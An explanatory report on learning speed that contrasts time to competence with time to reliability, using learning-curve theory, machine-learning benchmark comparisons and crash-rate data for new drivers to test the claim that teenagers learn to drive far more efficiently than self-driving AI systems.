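# Time to competence and time to reliability in human and AI learners

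## How learning speed is measured, and the comparison in dispute

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Researchers apply the term to people, animals and computer programs, and many think people learn far more from each hour or example than artificial neural networks do, often citing learning to drive. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until their output fits the examples they receive.

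The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the illustration its current form in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He wrote that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the 16 or so years in which the teenager developed physical intuition, he put this at least three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times) below the amount of data Waymo and Tesla have needed to train their self-driving systems. Counting those years is a generous allowance, since they contain about 93,000 waking hours, more than 4,000 times the hours of driving practice.

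### What twenty hours buy

The 20-hour figure predates Patel's essay. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, compared a teenager's 20 hours of learning to drive with the millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials that self-driving systems used. Even after that training, according to the article, the systems fell short of a person's ability to drive "reliably". The comparison therefore mixes two measures, the time a beginner takes to start driving and how dependably the machines drive once trained.

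An earlier version of the comparison, in *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN* of *Architects of Intelligence* (O'Reilly), set a higher standard for the human learner, who trains for 15 hours "without crashing into anything", while a machine would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to. But 15 crash-free hours beside an instructor are weak evidence of how often the same person will crash in the next 15,000 miles of driving alone.

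Getting a licence in Britain also usually takes more than 20 hours. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026) cites surveys in which people who had recently passed the test reported, on average, 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and another 13 to 20 with family or friends. In the United States, the *Graduated licensing calculator* from IIHS, an insurer-funded road-safety institute, lists Maine's requirement of 70 hours of supervised practice as the best of any state. Using 70 hours instead of 20 barely changes Patel's ratio, especially if the count includes the learner's previous 16 years of life. It is harder to establish what a new driver can do at the end of those hours. The Department for Transport distinguishes being able to pass a test from being ready for darkness, bad weather and heavy traffic, and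 notes that new drivers of every age have a higher risk of collision because they lack experience. British law puts all new drivers on probation for two years.

### Competence and reliability

This report distinguishes two measures of learning speed. Time to competence is the experience a learner needs to do a task acceptably in ordinary conditions. In driving, passing the test is a fair marker of competence. Time to reliability is the experience a learner needs to reduce the rate of serious failure to a stated low level, such as one injury crash per million miles.

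Time to competence and time to reliability can differ a great deal because serious failures are rare. Average performance hardly reflects these rare, serious failures, which are called tail failures. Suppose one driver has a bad crash every 50 years and another has one every 5. A passenger could not tell them apart on an ordinary day, and both would pass a 40-minute test. The difference shows only when failures are counted over a large exposure, meaning the number of miles, hours, operations or tasks observed. The size of the exposure also matters when comparing counts, since three crashes in 10 million miles is a rate 1,000 times lower than three crashes in 10,000 miles.

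Patel defines sample efficiency as the data a learner must see in a domain "in order to operate fluently and competently". This competence threshold fits the teenager. Waymo, however, sells rides in cars with no driver, and it kept gathering data after a car could first complete a short trip unaided. The teenager's figure may therefore cover only the data needed to reach competence, while the companies' figure may include data gathered well past that point. Learning speed can't be determined without specifying the level of performance the learner must reach.

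### The learning curve

A learning curve plots performance, or rate of failure, against amount of experience. For machine learning, Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give a stricter definition: the error to expect on new, unseen cases after training on n examples, averaged over the many sets of n examples that the learner might have received. The formula that researchers most often fit to such curves is

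e(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the amount of experience and e(n) is the failure rate after that much experience. The number a sets the height of the falling part of the curve; if c is zero, a is the failure rate at n = 1. The exponent b sets how steeply the failure rate falls. The floor, c, is the failure rate that remains however much more experience of the same kind the learner gets. A floor can come from the task (another driver runs a red light and no skill would have helped) or from the learner (a network is too small to represent the right behaviour). Viering and Loog think a floor is probably needed in any challenging real-world setting.

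When c is zero, the curve is a power law, so multiplying experience by a fixed factor always divides the failure rate by another fixed factor.

To find how much experience a learner needs to reach a target failure rate ε, set e(n) equal to ε, subtract c, divide by a and solve for n:

n = (a / (ε − c))^(1/b)

The time to reach a failure rate of ε is defined only if ε is above the learner's floor. A learner whose floor is one failure in 1,000 will never reach one in 10,000, no matter how much they practice.

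The difficulty of reducing failures depends mostly on the exponent, b. If the failure rate has no floor, cutting failures tenfold multiplies the experience needed by 10^(1/b). That is 10 times the experience if b = 1, 100 times if b = 0.5, and 10,000 times if b = 0.25. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) uses statistical theory to derive an exponent of 1/2 from the standard worst-case bound, and about 1 where some rule available to the learner makes no errors. Measured exponents for large neural networks are often lower. Viering and Loog report a range of 0.07 to 0.35 from experiments on translation, language, images and speech, and 0.3 to 0.7 from another group's work. At 0.35, a tenfold cut requires about 720 times the data. At 0.07, it requires about 200 trillion times the data, so more data alone will not achieve it.

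In Novikov's simple model of why failures fall this way, a learner meets one situation after another and masters each the first time it comes up, so its failure rate is the chance that the next situation is new. If all situations are equally common, the failure rate falls exponentially, and each further tenfold cut takes the same additional amount of practice. If a few situations are common and a long tail of others is rare, the curve is a power law, and each tenfold cut multiplies the total practice needed by the same factor. For example, when the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k², b is 1/2. The model leaves out generalisation, or applying a lesson from one situation to another, which is a large omission for both people and networks. But it shows that b can depend on how common the different situations are as much as on the learner.

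The formula is convenient, but some real curves do not follow it. Viering and Loog describe a study of 121 datasets in which some simple formula fitted well in 86 cases. An exponential was the best fit in 64 of these and the power law with a floor in 13. For deep networks, they call the power law only "a good candidate". An exponential and a power law can look alike early in a curve and diverge only after much more experience, so someone who has watched a learner become competent may have little idea how much more experience it will need to become reliable. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves on classification tasks, adds that earlier researchers were too quick to conclude that the large majority of curves fall steadily. A learner whose error rate sometimes rises can reach a target and then lose it again, so the useful figure for safety is the amount of experience after which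 the failure rate stays below the target.

### What counts as experience

Novikov also insists that statements about a curve's shape are meaningless unless the horizontal axis is specified, and the same is true of statements about speed. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, surpassed human world champions after days of playing against itself, while champions train for years. AlphaZero learned faster in calendar time but needed far more games. The researcher Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, puts its self-play at 40 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day about 11,000 years.

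Measured learning speed also depends on whether the count includes prior experience, which is whatever a learner brings to a task from earlier life, from evolution or from pretraining (a network's first, general training on a large body of data). François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) accounts for it by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Patel's 16 years are also an attempt to correct for prior experience, and even Byrnes, who believes the brain is the much more sample-efficient learner, calls the uncorrected driving comparison "apples-and-oranges".

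### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose the units and the starting point are settled, and two learners practise the same task. Learner A's failure rate on trial n is e = 0.3·n^(−0.3). Learner B's is e = 3·n^(−0.5), which applies only from the ninth trial on because it exceeds 100% before then. B starts with a much higher failure rate but improves more steeply, and both rates approach zero with enough practice.

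| Target failure rate | Trials A needs | Trials B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 39 | 900 |
| 1% | about 84,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.1% | about 180 million | 9 million |

Which learner is faster depends on the failure rate used as the threshold. A is 23 times as fast as B to reach 10%, but B is 20 times as fast as A to reach 0.1%. Their learning curves cross at 100,000 trials, where each fails a little under 1% of the time.

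A floor on the failure rate can have a similar effect and be harder to detect. If B has a floor of 0.05%, or one failure in 2,000, it reaches a 10% failure rate after 909 trials instead of 900, a difference too small to detect in an experiment. But it needs 36 million trials instead of 9 million to reach 0.1%. With a floor of 0.1%, it never reaches that rate.

This arithmetic shows only that a reversal is possible. Finding out whether any two actual learners reverse order requires measuring them at both ends of the curve.

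Machine-learning researchers have made such measurements on their own systems and found that the curves can cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of two standard methods, logistic regression and decision trees, on 36 datasets. The curves crossed in 15 of them, with logistic regression, the simpler method, ahead when data were scarce and decision trees ahead when data were plentiful. Researchers can also miss a crossing, because it may happen beyond the size of the largest dataset available.

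Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, trained the same image-recognition network twice with the same algorithm. The runs ended at error rates of 24.0% and 24.4%, and the run with the lower error rate changed several times during training. They call the direct comparison of two such error curves "ill-posed", since which run is faster depends on what counts as finished. They instead fix a target error rate in advance and time how long each run takes to reach it.

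A fixed target makes the comparison fair, but the choice of target can still determine which method ranks first. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 13 entries through AlgoPerf, the benchmark that grew out of this proposal, and found that making every target 12% easier moved an entry based on the training method Muon from sixth place to first. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, which gives an entry no credit on a task where it narrowly misses the target. The time needed to get from an easier target to the full one also varied widely between tasks. A baseline method reached a 10% looser target in about 5% of the time it took to reach the full target on a task that involved predicting ad clicks, but in about 75% of the time on a language task. These results are based on hours on a fixed set of chips, not amounts of data, so they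 bear on sample efficiency only by analogy.

*HuMam* (2025), which presents a method for training humanoid robots to move, measures learning speed by the amount of experience needed. The new method reached a score of 240 after 15.8 million samples, 13% fewer than the 18.2 million the older method needed. It reached 260 after 20.2 million samples, 42% fewer than the older method's 35.0 million. The new method needed fewer samples for both scores, but its percentage saving roughly tripled when the target rose by less than a tenth.

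These contests are all between machines, whereas Patel compares a machine with a teenager learning to drive. The only figure given for the teenager is the 20 hours at the start. The rest of the teenager's learning curve has to come from data on how new drivers do after the test, when they drive without an instructor.

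## Crash rates of new drivers by month and mile

New Jersey has unusually complete records of new drivers' crashes. *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2014) followed 410,230 people who got their first licence there between 2006 and 2009, at ages 17 to 20. The study linked the state's licence and crash files to count the police-reported crashes in each person's first 24 months of driving alone. It matched 98.4% of the New Jersey drivers under 21 who crashed to a licence record, and a hand check of 1,138 records suggested that almost every match was correct.

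These drivers went through graduated licensing, which lets beginners drive in harder conditions in stages. In New Jersey a learner first practises with a supervising adult for at least six months. The intermediate licence comes next, at 17 or later, and lasts at least a year. Its holder can drive alone, but not between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. or while using a phone, and can carry only one passenger unless a parent is in the car. The full licence, available from 18, lifts the passenger and night limits. Month 1 in the study is the first month of the intermediate licence.

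### The first two years

| Month of driving alone | Crashes per 10,000 drivers | Fall per month since the row above | Slope on logarithmic axes since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | | |
| 6 | 169 | 5.9% | −0.17 |
| 12 | 140 | 3.1% | −0.27 |
| 18 | 116 | 3.1% | −0.46 |
| 24 | 98 | 2.8% | −0.59 |

The crash rate fell by 57% in two years and was still falling when the data ended. After month 6 it fell by about 3% a month, which would halve it every 23 months. If an exponential curve, which falls by the same percentage each month, is drawn through the rates for months 6 and 24, it comes within 2 crashes per 10,000 drivers of the recorded rates for months 12 and 18.

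On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with a slope of −b. This line bends, from a slope of −0.17 over the first six months to about −0.5 over the second year, so no single power law in months since licensing fits. But the bend depends on when we start counting experience, and a driver in month 1 has already had at least six months of supervised practice. If we start counting 12 months before the licence, a power law with an exponent of 0.83 comes within about 3% of all five figures. Two years of data can't show which formula is right, although the two give different forecasts for later years.

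The smooth curve also describes a population, not any one driver. People who got their licence within a month of turning 17, about half of the total, averaged 0.34 crashes each over the two years, so most had none. A driver in this group could have no crashes whether or not they had become twice as safe. The group's monthly crash rate fell from 256 to 86 per 10,000 drivers, while the rate for people who started at 20 fell from 169 to 102, so age contributes to the curve as well as practice.

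Some drivers' crash rate rose again in the second year. Drivers could exchange the intermediate licence for a full one after 12 months, and 38% of those who had started at 17 or 18 did so in month 13. They crashed 24% more often that month than drivers who kept the intermediate licence. Those who switched in month 18 crashed 81% more often than those who still had not switched. Curry and colleagues checked whether the early switchers had been riskier drivers all along, and found that each group's rate rose only in the month of the switch. They suggest more miles, night driving or teenage passengers as possible causes. The drivers had presumably kept the skills they gained on the intermediate licence, but then drove in harder conditions or drove more, and monthly crash counts can't separate these two explanations.

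### Years three to five

Two years of records are too few to show how far crash rates fall. *Older Novice Driver Crashes in New Jersey* (Curry, Metzger and Williams, 2017) used the same state's records for 1,034,835 new drivers of all ages and reported rates into the fifth year. The 706,838 who started at 17 had 193 crashes per 10,000 drivers a month in their first three months. By the end of the second year the rate had halved to about 97. It averaged 44% of the starting rate in the third year and 39% in the fourth, and in the fifth it was 72 per 10,000.

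Both formulas that fitted the first two years predict too few crashes in year five. Extending the 3% monthly fall from 97 crashes per 10,000 drivers a month at the end of year two gives about 36 in year five, half of what the police recorded. The power law with a 12-month head start gives about 55. A curve that falls toward a floor of 68, with the gap above the floor shrinking by about 7% a month, fits better and stays within 6% of every rate reported for this group.

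Missing data probably did not create the floor. Drivers who leave New Jersey stay in the count, but the data omit their crashes elsewhere, so the recorded rates fall further below the true rates over time. Without that error, the curve would flatten sooner between years two and four. Year five is less certain because licences expire after four years, and drivers who moved away then drop out of the count.

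More driving is a more likely cause. A driver who gets safer per mile but drives more miles can have just as many crashes a month. Curry and colleagues had no mileage figures for their drivers, but they cite a national travel survey in which 18-year-olds drive far more than 17-year-olds. The kinds of driving also change. For people who started at 17, the overall crash rate had halved by the end of the second year, but the late-night crash rate was only 4% lower than at the beginning, when the night ban applied.

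### Crashes per mile

For *Driving experience, crashes and traffic citations of teenage beginning drivers* (2003), McCartt, Shabanova and Leaf telephoned 911 teenagers every six months through high school and asked about their crashes and driving. The risk of a first crash was 5.3% in the first month after licensing and averaged 2.5% a month over the next 11 months. According to the National Academies' *The Anatomy of Crashes Involving Young Drivers* (2007), the teenagers in this survey had 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles over their first 250 miles and 2.0 over the next 250, a drop of more than a third within perhaps a month of driving.

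These figures are rough because they rest on few crashes. A rate of 3.2 would mean about 73 crashes if all 911 teenagers had driven 250 miles, but some drove less, so the actual number was lower. The teenagers also reported minor collisions that no police officer saw, which helps explain why their first-month risk was more than twice the New Jersey figure. But the early fall in the crash rate is steeper when measured by distance than by calendar month, as one would expect if teenagers drive little at first.

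New drivers' crash rates also fell in other places, but at different speeds. The National Academies cite a study in which crash rates fell 41% by month 7 and 60% by month 24, an earlier fall than New Jersey's but to a similar end point. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics* reports that drivers in North Carolina were 50% more likely to crash in their first month than after a year, and nearly twice as likely as after two. The fall was slower in Ohio, where *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports 26 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first two months for those who started at 16, and about 130 in the first 12. That is 13 a month in the first two months and a little over 10 a month for the rest of the year.

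Nobody seems to have tracked crashes per mile in a large group of new drivers from their first months into middle age. The nearest substitute is to compare drivers of different ages in the same years. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) divided national crash counts for 2014 and 2015 by miles driven.

| Driver's age | All crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Million miles driven per fatal crash |
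|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 27 |
| 18–19 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 20–24 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 47 |
| 25–29 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 30–39 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 83 |
| 40–49 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 89 |
| 50–59 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 80 |
| 60–69 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 96 |

Crash rates hardly change between ages 30 and 59 and rise again after 70. A reasonable mature level is therefore the rate for ages 30 to 59, about 3.2 police-reported crashes per million miles, including 0.9 nonfatal injury crashes. Drivers aged 16 and 17 have 3.6 nonfatal injury crashes per million miles. The average 35-year-old driver would meet a standard of one injury crash per million miles, but the average 27-year-old would not, even though most people would consider a driver with that many years of experience competent.

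The mature level is still well above zero, partly because it includes crashes that other people caused.

Drivers aged 16 and 17 have about 4.5 times as many crashes per mile overall as drivers aged 30 to 59, but only about 3 times as many fatal ones. Experience and age together therefore reduce the fatal crash rate by a smaller factor than the overall crash rate. Even the younger group averages about 27 million miles per fatal crash.

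More recent figures show a wider gap. *Teenagers*, an IIHS overview by Weast that takes its mileage from a 2022 travel survey, puts the crash rate per mile of 16- to 19-year-olds at over 4 times that of everyone older, and their fatal crash rate at about 3 times. Regrouping the AAA Foundation's 2014–2015 figures into the same age bands gives ratios of about 2.6 and 2. A difference between the travel surveys is a simpler explanation for the increase than teenagers having become relatively worse drivers, because both ratios grew by about the same factor and both depend on the estimate of miles driven. Uncertainty about mileage alone can evidently change a per-mile comparison by half.

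### From supervised to solo driving

All of these curves begin on the first day of solo driving. NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* (2018) also covers the months before it. A US National Institutes of Health team led by Pnina Gershon used cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 Virginia teenagers to record them from the start of their learner's permits through their first year of solo driving, along with 131 of their parents in the same cars. While on the permit, the teenagers had crashes and near-crashes about as rarely as adults. In the first three months after getting a licence, they were eight times as likely to have one as in the last three months before it. Hard braking, rapid acceleration and sharp turns became four times as likely.

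The eightfold rise after the driving test reflects the end of supervision rather than a sudden drop in skill. Until then, an adult had chosen which roads and weather to drive in, watched for hazards and spoken up, and the teenager had driven with a parent watching. So the learner's clean record, like the 15 crash-free hours in LeCun's comparison, was the work of both people. A later National Academies analysis of 82 teenagers in a supervised-practice study found the same pattern, with fewer safety-critical events per hour in the permit phase than in any later phase.

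Beginners learn basic car control quickly. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, cite one of the few studies on the subject, in which most beginners learned to steer, brake, turn and hold a lane reasonably well in about six hours. They find no comparable figure for the judgement that driving alone requires. Required or recommended supervised practice ranges from about 50 hours in the United States to 100 in Queensland and 120 in Victoria. They note that no body of evidence supports any of these numbers.

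Graduated licensing addresses the gap between competence and reliability by letting people drive alone once they are competent but keeping them, for a while, out of the conditions in which an unreliable driver does the most damage. New Zealand introduced it in 1987, Florida adopted it in 1996, and every other US state has since adopted it in some form. IIHS recommends a permit at 16, 70 hours of supervised practice, an intermediate licence at 17, no driving after 8 p.m. and no teenage passengers. Evaluations in the United States, Canada and Australia have found substantial reductions in crashes, according to Weast, and raising the licensing age from 16 to 17 is associated with a 13% lower rate of fatal crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds.

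It is less clear whether anyone learns faster under these rules. Simons-Morton and Ehsani say that the benefit could come from the extra practice or just from less driving, and that existing evaluations can't separate the two. If it comes from less driving, graduated licensing reduces crashes during the learning period, but drivers still need as many miles to learn.

### The missing decline in instrumented cars

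Gershon's team also found that crashes and near-crashes did not become less frequent over the first year of solo driving, which seems to contradict the police data. According to the NICHD release, one would expect a consistent fall "if teenagers were learning from their experiences".

A larger study, *Crash rates over time among younger and older drivers* (Simons-Morton, Gershon and colleagues, 2020), got a similar result. It used data from SHRP 2, a national project that fitted the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers with cameras, sensors and GPS. The study compared all 254 drivers aged 16 and 17 with random samples of about 200 from each of three older groups. Over 24 months, the youngest drivers had 0.95 crashes per 10,000 miles, compared with 0.50 for those aged 18 to 20, 0.37 for those aged 21 to 25 and 0.17 for those aged 35 to 55. The youngest group's crash rate showed no statistically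 significant decline over that period.

Small samples can account for most of this. The youngest group's raw crash rate did fall by 29%, from 124 crashes in 1.40 million miles during their first year in the study to 25 in 0.39 million miles during their second. A simple 95% margin of error for this change runs from a fall of more than half to a rise of 10%. In New Jersey, people who started at exactly 17 had 39% fewer crashes in their second year than in their first, which is well within that range. By the last three months, only 31 of the 254 teenagers were still taking part, and they had one crash between them.

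The study also missed much of the steepest part of the curve. The 16- and 17-year-olds had been driving for an average of 1.3 years when they joined, including supervised practice, so their first three months in the study were usually not their first three months of driving alone.

The numbers are even smaller for the Virginia teenagers. *Learner driver experience and teenagers' crash risk*, a study by the same research team, records 49 crashes during independent driving that damaged property or were serious enough to report to the police. Spread over a year, that is about 12 per quarter, and chance alone will often move a count of 12 by 3 or 4 in either direction. Near-crashes are more common, so the combined count of crashes and near-crashes varies less by chance, and sample size is a weaker explanation for the flat combined rate.

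The definition of failure may matter more there. Police in New Jersey must record a crash only if it causes injury or more than $500 in damage, according to *Driver's Licensure and Driving Outcomes Among Youths With Mood Disorders*. SHRP 2 counted any contact with another object and any departure from the road, even with no damage, and its rate for 16- and 17-year-olds is nearly seven times the national police-reported rate. The Virginia study also counted every last-moment swerve or stop that avoided a collision. If new drivers learn to avoid bad crashes sooner than close calls, the police-reported crash rate will fall while the number of close calls stays level.

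The evidence for that is thin. In New Jersey, crashes with at least a moderate injury fell to 35% of their starting rate by year four, only slightly further than all crashes, which fell to 39%. In SHRP 2, which counts scrapes, the youngest drivers' rate was 4.0 times that of 35- to 55-year-olds after statistical adjustment, close to the ratio of 4.5 in police reports. Counting minor crashes therefore raises everyone's rate but changes the ratio between age groups little. An earlier instrumented-car study, described by Simons-Morton and colleagues, found a fall in crashes and near-crashes after nine months. The decline is almost certainly real, because the police records cover hundreds of thousands of drivers and the evidence on the other side comes from a few hundred volunteers, but its size for minor events remains uncertain.

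### How long a driver takes to become reliable

None of these sources gives crash rates per mile for the whole period, so estimating a driver's time to reliability means combining them. Volunteers in SHRP 2 drove about 6,000 miles a year at 16 and 17, 8,000 at 18 to 20 and 10,000 at 21 to 25, which gives a rough conversion from years to distance. The table follows a driver licensed at 17, assuming 10,000 miles a year from 21 to 30.

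| Level reached | Years after the licence | Miles driven alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per month at half the starting rate | just under 2 | 12,000 |
| Crashes per month roughly level | 3 | 22,000 |
| Crashes per mile within twice the mature level | about 4 | 30,000 |
| Crashes per mile at the mature level | 13 or more | 120,000 or more |

The first two rows come from the New Jersey follow-up and the last two from the AAA Foundation's rates by age. A driver's time to reliability is therefore between 3 and 13 years, or 22,000 to 120,000 miles, depending mostly on how close to the mature crash rate the driver must get. If the standard is twice the mature rate, a reasonable single estimate is 4 years and 30,000 miles.

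At an average of 30 miles an hour, the range is roughly 700 to 4,000 hours of driving. Learners practice for 20 to 70 hours before the test, so a person needs about 10 to 200 times as much driving to become reliable as to become competent.

The long end of the range is the weaker one. It comes from comparing people of different ages in 2014 and 2015, not from following the same people as they aged, and some of the drivers in their late twenties had only recently learned. People also change how and when they drive as they get older, regardless of practice, so 120,000 miles probably overstates how much driving the learning takes. The short end probably understates it, because a monthly crash rate can level off when drivers are covering more miles, even if their rate per mile is still improving.

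Other evidence makes an estimate of less than two years hard to defend. Simons-Morton and Ehsani write that new drivers learn fastest in the first 1,000 miles and first six months, then improve more slowly over years. A California study summarised by Simons-Morton and colleagues followed new drivers aged 16 to 20 for two to three years. These drivers crashed more often than drivers aged 25 to 35 throughout that time. The crash rate of those who had started at 16 did not fall significantly below its starting level until the third year.

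## What new drivers are still learning

Learning could explain why new drivers' crash rates fall month after month, but so could other changes. New drivers mature while they practise, and they change how much and where they drive. People who get a licence as soon as they turn 17 also differ from people who wait.

### Experience and age

In the New Jersey records, drivers who had just turned 18 and had been driving alone for a year had 141 crashes per 10,000 drivers that month. Drivers of the same age in their first month of driving alone had 212. The drivers with a year's experience had a third fewer crashes, and their age can't explain the gap.

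Curry and colleagues also report first-month figures by starting age, which allow a rough estimate of the effect of maturity. People who started within a month of turning 17 had 256 crashes per 10,000 in their first month, so starting a year later was associated with 17% fewer crashes. By this estimate, experience lowered the early starters' rate over their first year about twice as much as age did.

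Maturity may account for less than the full 17%. People who started between 17½ and 18 had a first-month rate of 195, lower than the 212 for those who started at exactly 18. Maturity is unlikely to lower the rate that quickly and then stop, so part of the gap probably reflects who gets a licence on the first possible day and how much they then drive. In the sixth month, the rates were nearly the same for every starting age, between 161 and 174. Similarly, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2017) reports that in its earlier studies, people who first got a licence at 18 to 20 crashed about as often as equally inexperienced younger drivers, and much more often than others their own age.

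The same-age comparison is between different people, which weakens it. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Driver's License and Crash Patterns for Young Drivers* reports that in the New Jersey areas with the highest share of non-Hispanic white residents, 92% of teenagers had a licence by 18, compared with 39% in the areas with the lowest share. Curry and colleagues cite evidence that poorer teenagers get their licences later and crash more. Some of the 212 may therefore reflect differences between people who get their licences early and those who wait.

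Following one group over time avoids that problem, although its members get older as they practise. Among people who started at 18, the monthly rate fell from 204 in the first month to 137 in the twelfth, also a drop of a third. The two methods have different faults but give the same result, so most of the first-year fall is probably due to experience of some kind.

In Ohio, people who started driving at 16 had a 27% lower crash rate over their first two months than people who started at 18, and a 14% lower rate over their first year, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, whose researchers led the study. Ohio requires professional lessons and graduated licensing only for those who start before 18. The training and restrictions, or the kind of person who goes through them, evidently outweighed any advantage of being two years older.

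### Changes in mileage

The monthly crash rate could still fall without anyone getting better at driving, if people drove less over time. *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months* (Foss, Martell and colleagues, 2011) provides the best data for checking this. It classified the 256,975 crashes that 629,144 people licensed in North Carolina at 16 or 17 had in their first three years of unsupervised driving. The monthly rate fell by 58%, from 228 to 97 per 10,000 drivers.

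One rough correction for mileage makes the fall in crash rates look larger, and another makes it look smaller. Foss and colleagues cite a national travel survey in which 19-year-olds drove 117% more than 16-year-olds. If North Carolina's drivers increased their mileage that much, their crash rate per mile fell by about 80%. The other correction uses crashes in which a driver was hit while stopped. That driver is usually not at fault, so the number of such crashes should roughly track how much a group drives. These crashes rose slightly for nine or ten months and then fell, ending 42% below where they began. If these crashes tracked mileage exactly, the group was driving much less by the third year, perhaps because some drivers had moved away, and the crash rate per mile fell by only 27%. The decline could also mean that experienced drivers stop less abruptly and so get hit less often.

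Instrumented cars measure distance directly, so researchers don't have to estimate it, but these studies cover few drivers. Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2014), in *Variability in Crash and Near-Crash Risk among Novice Teenage Drivers*, used such cars to record 42 teenagers. The teenagers had 9.2 crashes and near-crashes per 10,000 km in their first three months and 5.8 in months 16 to 18, a fall of 37%.

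### Which crashes fall fastest

Total mileage also can't explain why some kinds of crash fall much faster than others, because driving less should reduce them all at about the same rate. The table shows a selection of crash types from North Carolina. One crash can appear in several rows.

| Kind of crash or error | Month 1, per 10,000 drivers | Month 36, per 10,000 drivers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
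| Failing to yield | 46 | 9 | −81% |
| Turning left | 39 | 9 | −78% |
| Overcorrecting | 12 | 3 | −74% |
| Too fast for conditions | 26 | 8 | −70% |
| Inattention | 47 | 15 | −68% |
| All crashes | 228 | 97 | −58% |
| Failing to reduce speed | 37 | 18 | −52% |
| Rear-end collision | 55 | 31 | −44% |
| Hit while stopped | 14 | 8 | −42% |
| Hitting an animal | 1.4 | 4.0 | nearly tripled |
| Driver had been drinking | 0.6 | 2.5 | about quadrupled |

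Crashes from failing to yield fell by two-thirds relative to the number of drivers hit while stopped. Even if that number is the right measure of how much the group drove, the drop is hard to explain by anything but learning. Foss and colleagues attribute the errors that fell quickly to a lack of understanding, which practice soon corrects. They call this "cluelessness", a term from a 2003 study by McKnight and McKnight, who contrasted it with carelessness.

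Speeding fits the same pattern, since speeding crashes fell faster than crashes in general. They should have fallen slowly or even risen if teenagers mostly sped because they were growing overconfident. Exceeding the limit or going too fast for conditions also made up only about 12% of the errors police recorded for young drivers. But about 31% of fatal crashes among drivers of all ages involve speeding, and slightly more among teenagers. Learning to avoid ordinary collisions may therefore do less to prevent deaths. That would fit the fact that the gap between young and mature drivers is smaller in fatal crashes than in crashes overall.

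Rear-end collisions increased over the first two months and then fell in a nearly straight line, without the steep early drop of a learning curve. New drivers could be improving more than this shows if they are also spending more time on the road. Foss and colleagues also suspect that new drivers habitually follow too closely and brake late because they don't yet act on what they know.

Police reports are a limited guide here. Officers recorded no contributing action by the young driver in nearly a third of the crashes, and they can seldom tell whether a driver was paying attention unless the driver admits it. The fast early fall in crashes is a little surprising, because all these drivers had held a learner's permit for a year. Foss and colleagues suggest that part of what they still lacked was self-control, which a teenager can hardly practise with a parent in the car.

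### Mistakes in ordinary situations

Over three years, crashes in which the young driver failed to yield fell by 37 per 10,000 drivers a month, which was more than a quarter of the fall in all crashes.

New drivers in North Carolina were already competent at left turns by any normal standard, but they kept improving for three years. Assuming ten left turns a day, they had one left-turn crash per 77,000 turns in their first month of driving and one per 345,000 in their 36th.

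Morris, Craig and Mirman (2021), in *Tools for transport*, describe an on-road study in which 54% of young learners made at least one critical error, compared with 5% of licensed adults. The most common error in both groups was entering oncoming traffic unsafely. Trouble with basic operation of the car accounted for less than a tenth of errors. Morris and colleagues add that young drivers crash in much the same situations as adults, but more often per mile. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State*, attribute 75% of young novices' crashes to driver error, particularly in detecting and responding to hazards.

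Experiments on hazard perception partly support this. *Personality Traits and Beliefs About Peers’ On-Road Behaviors* describes three in which people watched video clips of traffic and tried to spot what was about to go wrong. Experienced drivers did better than novices in all three. But *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) cites a small study that tested new drivers one, five and nine months after they got their licences and found no substantial differences. The tests seem to detect what people learn over years of driving, but it is less clear that they detect whatever improves in the months when crash rates fall fastest.

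Day and colleagues interviewed 13 new British drivers about those months, most of them three times. At first the drivers worried about stalling and were unsure where to look at junctions. By the second or third interview they handled the car without thinking about it and felt able to predict what other drivers would do. They also drove faster, followed more closely and pulled out into smaller gaps. These changes are surprising in people whose crash risk should be falling, and they suggest that the drivers were using some of their new skill to get places sooner. The interviews are limited evidence, because none of the 13 had crashed and people don't always know what they have learned.

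Simons-Morton and Ehsani argue that competent beginners are so uneven partly because handling the car takes up most of their attention and leaves little for the road. In simulators, novices drive worse when they have to do a memory task at the same time. They also get poor feedback on the road, since a driver who misjudges a gap usually faces no consequences and may never notice the mistake.

This suggests that much of a new driver's excess risk comes from common situations that they usually handle well but sometimes handle badly. Unusual events they have never encountered, which people often blame for machines' errors, seem to matter less. New drivers encounter left turns in their first lessons and can still get one wrong a year later, whereas in Novikov's simple model of learning curves, a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up.

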